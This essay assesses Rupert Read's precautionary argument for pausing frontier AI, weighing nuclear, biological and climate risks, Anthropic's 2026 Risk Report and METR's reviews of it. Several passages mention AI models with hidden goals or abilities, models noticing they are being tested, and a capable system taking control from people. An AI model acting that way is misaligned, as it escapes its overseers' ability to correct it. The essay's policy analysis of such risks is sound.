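Accidental nuclear war is one of the two dangers that could plausibly end in ruin. In 2023 Read published an essay imagining that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's warning of incoming American missiles, had followed protocol. Paydesk's *Rupert Read*, a profile on a booking site for journalists, summarizes the essay and attributes the world's escape to Petrov's bravery and good sense. AI could make such an escape less likely even if it controlled no weapons. Officers might trust a sophisticated warning system more than Petrov trusted his, or have less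 time to question it. If war followed, soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine far from the fighting. Some people would probably survive, but nobody knows whether they could rebuild.

The other is synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. An engineered virus would closely fit the 2014 paper's idea of systemic harm, because it copies itself and travels with its hosts. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered, so a virus would have to be worse than that to cause ruin.

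It is unclear how much AI helps anyone to make such a thing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that chatbots had not yet turned beginners into capable virologists. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, experts may gain more than novices because they already have the manual skills, and the models have improved since.

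A "complete financial/economic meltdown" would be terrible but probably not ruinous. If many banks relied on the same few AI models, the models might all sell at once and turn a small shock into a crash. But farms, factories and skills would survive, and economies recovered from the crashes of 1929 and 2008. AI's high energy use could lead to ruin only by worsening climate change, if climate change itself is ruinous.

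Disinformation and polarisation do harm mainly by making other threats harder to handle. A divided public that trusts no source of news will respond badly to a pandemic, for example. Read also fears a "reign of deep-fake terror", made more insidious because it is personalised. A criminal might clone a daughter's voice and use it to beg her parents for a ransom. Such attacks could ruin many lives, but it is hard to see how they could easily destroy humanity.

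Read's most distinctive worry is that AI will slowly wear away "the quality/felt-reality of human relationships". People might come to confide in chatbots instead of friends, or stop believing that the messages they receive are from a person. The change would be too gradual to raise the alarm on any one day. His abstract offers no evidence that this is happening, and people can change their habits, so the harm falls short of ruin. The weaker kind of precaution that the 2014 paper applied to cigarettes suits this worry better.

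### AI and climate change as accelerators

Only two of these routes could plausibly lead directly to ruin, and AI is not the root cause of either. Read's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that AI is "a likely accelerator of most trends toward the polycrisis", a set of global crises that make one another worse. Climate change can act in a similar way, as when drought aggravates a war that had other causes.

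Small accelerations of existing threats can add up, even if AI creates no new threat and makes no single one much worse. Suppose civilisation faces five independent threats, each with a constant 0.2% chance of causing ruin in any year. Its chance of surviving a century is about 37% (0.998⁵⁰⁰). If AI raises each annual risk by half, to 0.3%, that chance falls to about 22% (0.997⁵⁰⁰).

By the same arithmetic, if AI cut each risk by a third, the chance of surviving the century would rise to about 51%. Other speakers in Vienna gave examples of AI doing good, such as warning of floods early and tracking new diseases. Read needs to show that the harm outweighs these benefits, which a list of dangers can't do. His argument is stronger where the benefit and the harm differ in kind, since better flood warnings would not compensate anyone for a nuclear war.

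In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman takes the comparison with climate further, accusing liberals and academics of treating AI as the right once treated global warming. He cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 dismissed chatbots as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Read has a similarly low opinion of the machines but draws the opposite conclusion from Chomsky about the danger, so Bregman's accusation mostly doesn't apply to him.

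It is also somewhat unfair to Chomsky, because the evidence on climate differs from the evidence on AI. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and physics explains how it warms the planet. AI has no comparable unit of danger and no agreed curve relating a model's ability to the harm it does, so the argument Norman, Read and colleagues made about accelerating climate damage doesn't automatically apply to AI.

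In another respect, AI is an easier problem than climate change. Greenhouse gases come from farms, factories and homes all over the world, while a few identifiable companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company can also switch off a model on its own servers, whereas much of the carbon dioxide we emit will stay in the air for centuries. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. The harm is then as hard to reverse as the spread of modified genes that Read and his co-authors feared.

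### If Read is wrong about machine intelligence

Even if AI does surpass people in nearly every intellectual task, most of Read's warnings would still hold, and some would become more serious. A model that understood biology better than any scientist could give a terrorist far more help than the models in Hong's trial gave the novices. The companies that controlled it would have more power than any company has now. A more intelligent AI might be less likely to mistake a real network for a simulation, but if it had learned the wrong goal, it would also be better at pursuing that goal.

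Read's ranking of the dangers is mistaken. He plays down the possibility of AI "consciously driving" a crisis, but a highly capable system could take control from people whether or not it was conscious. If people could never regain control, that could amount to ruin even if many of them survived. Read doesn't list this danger, though it would give him a more direct argument for precaution than any he names, because it doesn't depend on AI accelerating a war or a pandemic.

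## Whether precaution supports a pause in AI development

In his Vienna abstract, Read names two ways to respond to largely unregulated AI: "policy-action and political contestation". He doesn't say which laws he wants, and he doesn't ask for a pause, meaning a halt to training or releasing more capable models. He comes closest in the 2023 essay, where he and Torres asked MacAskill why society should not seek moratoriums, but they didn't propose any terms. The case for a pause is therefore an inference from Read's principle, and he might not accept it.

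Others have been more explicit. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, published in The Conversation, defended the request. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate campaigner McKibben (2026) lists pollution, lost jobs and the chance of mass death as "pretty good reasons to pull the plug on this technology".

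Read has focused mostly on climate. The Forum's *Steering Humanity through AI & Climate Risk*, the notice for a public debate in Norwich in November 2025, listed him to speak on climate and his colleague Jake Newman on AI. In October 2026 he and Caroline Lucas, a former leader of the Green Party, published a report on how to make climate action popular. ClimateGenn's *Climate Popularism*, a summary of an interview with them, covers energy bills, food security and local decision-making, but not AI.

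The regulation he wants could still amount to a pause. Medicines regulators already put the burden of proof on the maker, since a company can't sell a new drug until trials show it is safe enough. If a government licensed frontier AI the same way and required the near-certainty of safety that Read and his co-authors demand, no company could go ahead until it met that standard. The European Union's AI Act, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes as an official application of the precautionary principle, is much milder. It makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't make them prove near-certain safety before training.

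### The argument

Applied to AI, Read's principle gives the following argument.

1. Frontier AI might cause ruin.
2. Its developers must therefore show that it is safe.
3. They have not shown this.
4. Stopping carries no comparable risk of ruin.

So development should stop until they do.

Read thinks AI could destroy humanity by making war or engineered disease more likely. But much of what he fears comes from models that already exist. A halt to training would leave today's chatbots and voice-cloning tools running, and companies would keep profiting from them. Rules on how people may use AI would do more against deep-fakes and disinformation than a pause would.

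A pause addresses Read's fears better where more capable AI is more dangerous, as with engineered viruses and early warning of nuclear attack. It also fits his advice to introduce new technologies slowly.

People who expect superintelligence have a further reason for a pause, which Read plays down. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The precautionary principle requires only a credible threat of ruin, so someone can reject that figure and still apply the principle. Once the threat is credible, the principle puts the burden of proof on developers. The remaining questions are whether they have met it and what would be lost by stopping.

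### Have developers shown that frontier AI is safe?

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued in detail that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It judged it "very unlikely" that the models had severe misalignment that appeared across most situations but had gone unnoticed. If they did, it thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

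Those words are well short of near-certainty. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it is 2% (0.05 × 0.4). The chance of an actual catastrophe is lower, because the model would also have to be capable of causing one. Anthropic lists reasons it might be wrong about that too. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, they might notice they are being tested more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

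METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July.

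A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research. The reviewers, who had much wider access to Anthropic's data than those in the first review, again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

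How much these reviews count against a pause depends on the standard of proof. Someone who weighs costs and benefits can take an informed outsider's best guess that the risk is low as a good reason to continue, but a best guess doesn't meet Read's standard of near-certainty. Both verdicts also concern models that Anthropic had already built. They are a fair reason to keep using those models, but they provide little evidence about the safety of the more capable models that a pause would prevent.

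A developer could object that the test is impossible to pass because nobody can study a model that nobody is allowed to build, though researchers could still study existing models and train small ones during a pause. But if tendencies can change suddenly as models grow, work on small models will never make anyone nearly certain about large ones, and a pause that waits for near-certainty may never end. Read might not mind, as he already accepts that precaution would seriously slow technological progress. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a ban has to accept a lower standard and then say how much risk is tolerable, which Read avoids doing.

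### Would stopping be safe?

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would keep developing AI. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that a pause would leave AI to be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". The campaign group PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wants an international agreement, not for Britain to stop alone. The agreement would pause the most powerful systems until there is a clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely.

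Read can also answer Kendall that a national disadvantage is not ruin, so under his principle it can't justify a risk of ruin. But one version of her objection does concern ruin. Suppose a careful company would run a 5% risk of ruin in building some system, while a careless rival would run a 10% risk. If the careful company stops and the rival builds the system instead, the risk doubles. If both agree to stop, the system poses no risk for as long as the agreement holds. Read's principle therefore strongly supports a halt that binds everyone, but gives much weaker support to a halt by only the most careful company. This doesn't mean the careful company may do as it likes, because the same reasoning would let every company excuse any risk slightly smaller than its worst competitor's.

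The record is mixed on whether a general halt is possible in practice. Ethics Unwrapped recounts that many American AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances of caution in 2023, and that these largely lapsed, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a strong model in early 2025. Treaties are more binding, but states break those too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which Read and Torres's essay presents as a model, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Frontier AI should be easier to police than biological weapons, because training it takes large data centres with specialised chips, whereas a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. That advantage will shrink if better methods allow companies to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

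A second objection is that a pause would cost humanity the benefits of AI, perhaps for good. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment and the falling price of computing drive progress in AI. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors away and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. The author thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

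Read would reject that comparison on principle. He also doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence, so he would hardly count its absence as a loss. The prediction is also doubtful, since AI went through slumps in the 1970s and the late 1980s and investors came back both times.

The argument about computing is a stronger objection to Read's position. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a ten-year pause. Companies could then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps, with less chance to learn from small failures. Read would therefore need rules for restarting development as well as for halting it.

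The most direct objection to his principle is that AI might prevent other catastrophes. Speakers at the Vienna conference gave modest examples, and Bossert and colleagues add that AI can monitor emissions and manage energy use. A pause on frontier models would interrupt little of this, because existing or specialised systems can do it. PauseAI would exempt systems built for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis. The main loss would be whatever only a more capable general model could do, such as designing a vaccine in time to stop an unusually deadly pandemic.

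Read's pessimism about the climate, evident in the title of his book *This Civilisation is Finished*, makes it harder for him to dismiss the argument that AI could reduce other risks. Suppose that civilisation has a 30% chance of surviving the century without more advanced AI, and that AI would raise its chance of surviving all other threats to 50%. Even if AI itself carried a 10% risk of ruin, the overall chance of survival would rise to 45% (0.9 × 0.5). Developing AI would improve the odds as long as AI's own risk stayed below 40%. For an optimist who thinks AI would raise the chance from 90% to 95%, the limit is only about 5%. So the worse someone thinks our prospects are, the more risk from AI they should be willing to take, provided that AI would help with the other threats.

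Read's condition that a ruin-free alternative must exist is also difficult to meet here. He believes business as usual is likely to end in collapse, so continuing it without new AI models is not free of ruin either. He therefore has to compare a pause combined with serious climate action against the other options and choose the one with the lowest overall risk.

Read can still argue that AI wouldn't help enough. We already know how to insulate houses, build wind farms and stop clearing forests, and the obstacles are mostly politics and money. If AI strengthens the companies that resist change and uses a great deal of electricity, it could lower the chance of surviving the climate crisis. This reply is persuasive about climate change, but less so about pandemics, where a faster vaccine might be what is missing.

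### A pause by one company

A pause by a single company would achieve much less than a general halt. Suppose the leading developer delays its next model by six weeks to improve security, while a competitor three weeks behind carries on. The competitor then releases the first model of that ability, only three weeks later than the leader would have.

Such a delay may still be worth having if the security work succeeds, but it is not the pause that Read's principle would require. A company that fixes only the length of its delay sets no safety standard that others could check, and it decides for itself when to resume. The 2023 letter addressed every laboratory but had a similar weakness, because six months can pass without anyone learning whether the next model is safe. PauseAI's *A new phase for PauseAI* calls instead for governments to sign a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful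 systems, and for consensus on safety. Together, these would come much closer to Read's principle, because they would cover rivals and keep the burden of proof on developers for as long as the pause lasts.

### Bradbrook's advice to activists

Gail Bradbrook, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion, has addressed the question more directly than Read has. She wrote *The messy landscape of artificial intelligence ethics and risk* (Bradbrook, 2024) for environmental campaigners who might be asked to join protests about AI. In it, she says that the demand to pause artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks and can manage them "is of course sensible and follows the precautionary principle".

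Bradbrook also warned campaigners to find out whom they would be helping. AI companies might stress the worst dangers, present themselves as the only people able to prevent them, and then ask for a pause in which to write rules that suit them, which she compared to putting foxes in charge of the hen house. Her suspicion resembles Read's worry about those who profit from AI, and it is a good reason to ask who decides when a pause ends. But a company can exploit a real danger, so her suspicion doesn't give good reason to think the dangers are invented.

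Her advice on development is harder to reconcile with a pause. She tells technologists who work for the liberation of the global south not to hold back, because she doesn't believe anyone will make bad actors stop. Kendall expressed the same fear about different rivals. If every group that trusts its own motives claims this exemption, no one will pause development.

Bradbrook and Read differ most over methods. She urges activists not to hold back from civil disobedience, and calls reformist programmes "actively dangerous" because they waste time. She also wants a standing global assembly, guided by indigenous communities, to have a role in regulating AI. Read wants radical changes too, but through a broad movement. In a May 2024 podcast listed on Castbox, he said it was time to welcome more people into the climate movement rather than get more radical. His approach looks more promising for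 an international pause, because governments would have to maintain the pause through several elections, and that takes wide support. Protest may still help to put the subject on the agenda, as Extinction Rebellion did for climate change.

### Adapting to AI

Besides political action, Read proposes that people prepare for a future shaped by AI and climate extremes. The publisher Permanent Publications credits him with the concept of transformative adaptation, which means preparing for climate damage by changing how communities live, not only by protecting the present order. For example, a coastal town could restore a salt marsh that softens storms, stores carbon and shelters wildlife, instead of just building a higher sea wall. In the Vienna abstract, he pairs this idea with "strategic adaptation". According to the launch discussion in Tilleray's *Climate Popularism* (2026), an earlier Climate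 Majority Project report called SAFER, which Read co-wrote, introduced strategic adaptation.

The title of the Vienna talk refers to "a relocalised future", in which communities would presumably meet more of their needs close to home. The abstract doesn't explain how this would protect anyone from AI, but the 2014 paper's account of systemic harm suggests that a society with fewer vital connections is less vulnerable to failures elsewhere. A town that grows much of its food and can trade in cash would cope better if faulty AI brought down the banks. People who often meet face to face are also harder to fool with a cloned voice.

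Connections can help as well as harm, however. When a local harvest fails, trade brings in food from elsewhere, while a town that relied only on its own fields would go hungry. The sensible version of relocalisation keeps those links but makes sure people can manage without them for a while.

Unlike a pause, adaptation can begin in a single town, without waiting for rivals or a treaty. It can also keep some disasters from being ruinous. Communities with stores of food and practical skills would have a better chance of rebuilding after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. But adaptation only helps if there are survivors, as does Read's hope that a new civilisation will emerge from the "pupa" of this one or, failing that, from its ashes. If AI could kill everyone, the only protection is to prevent that, so local resilience can't replace regulation or a pause.
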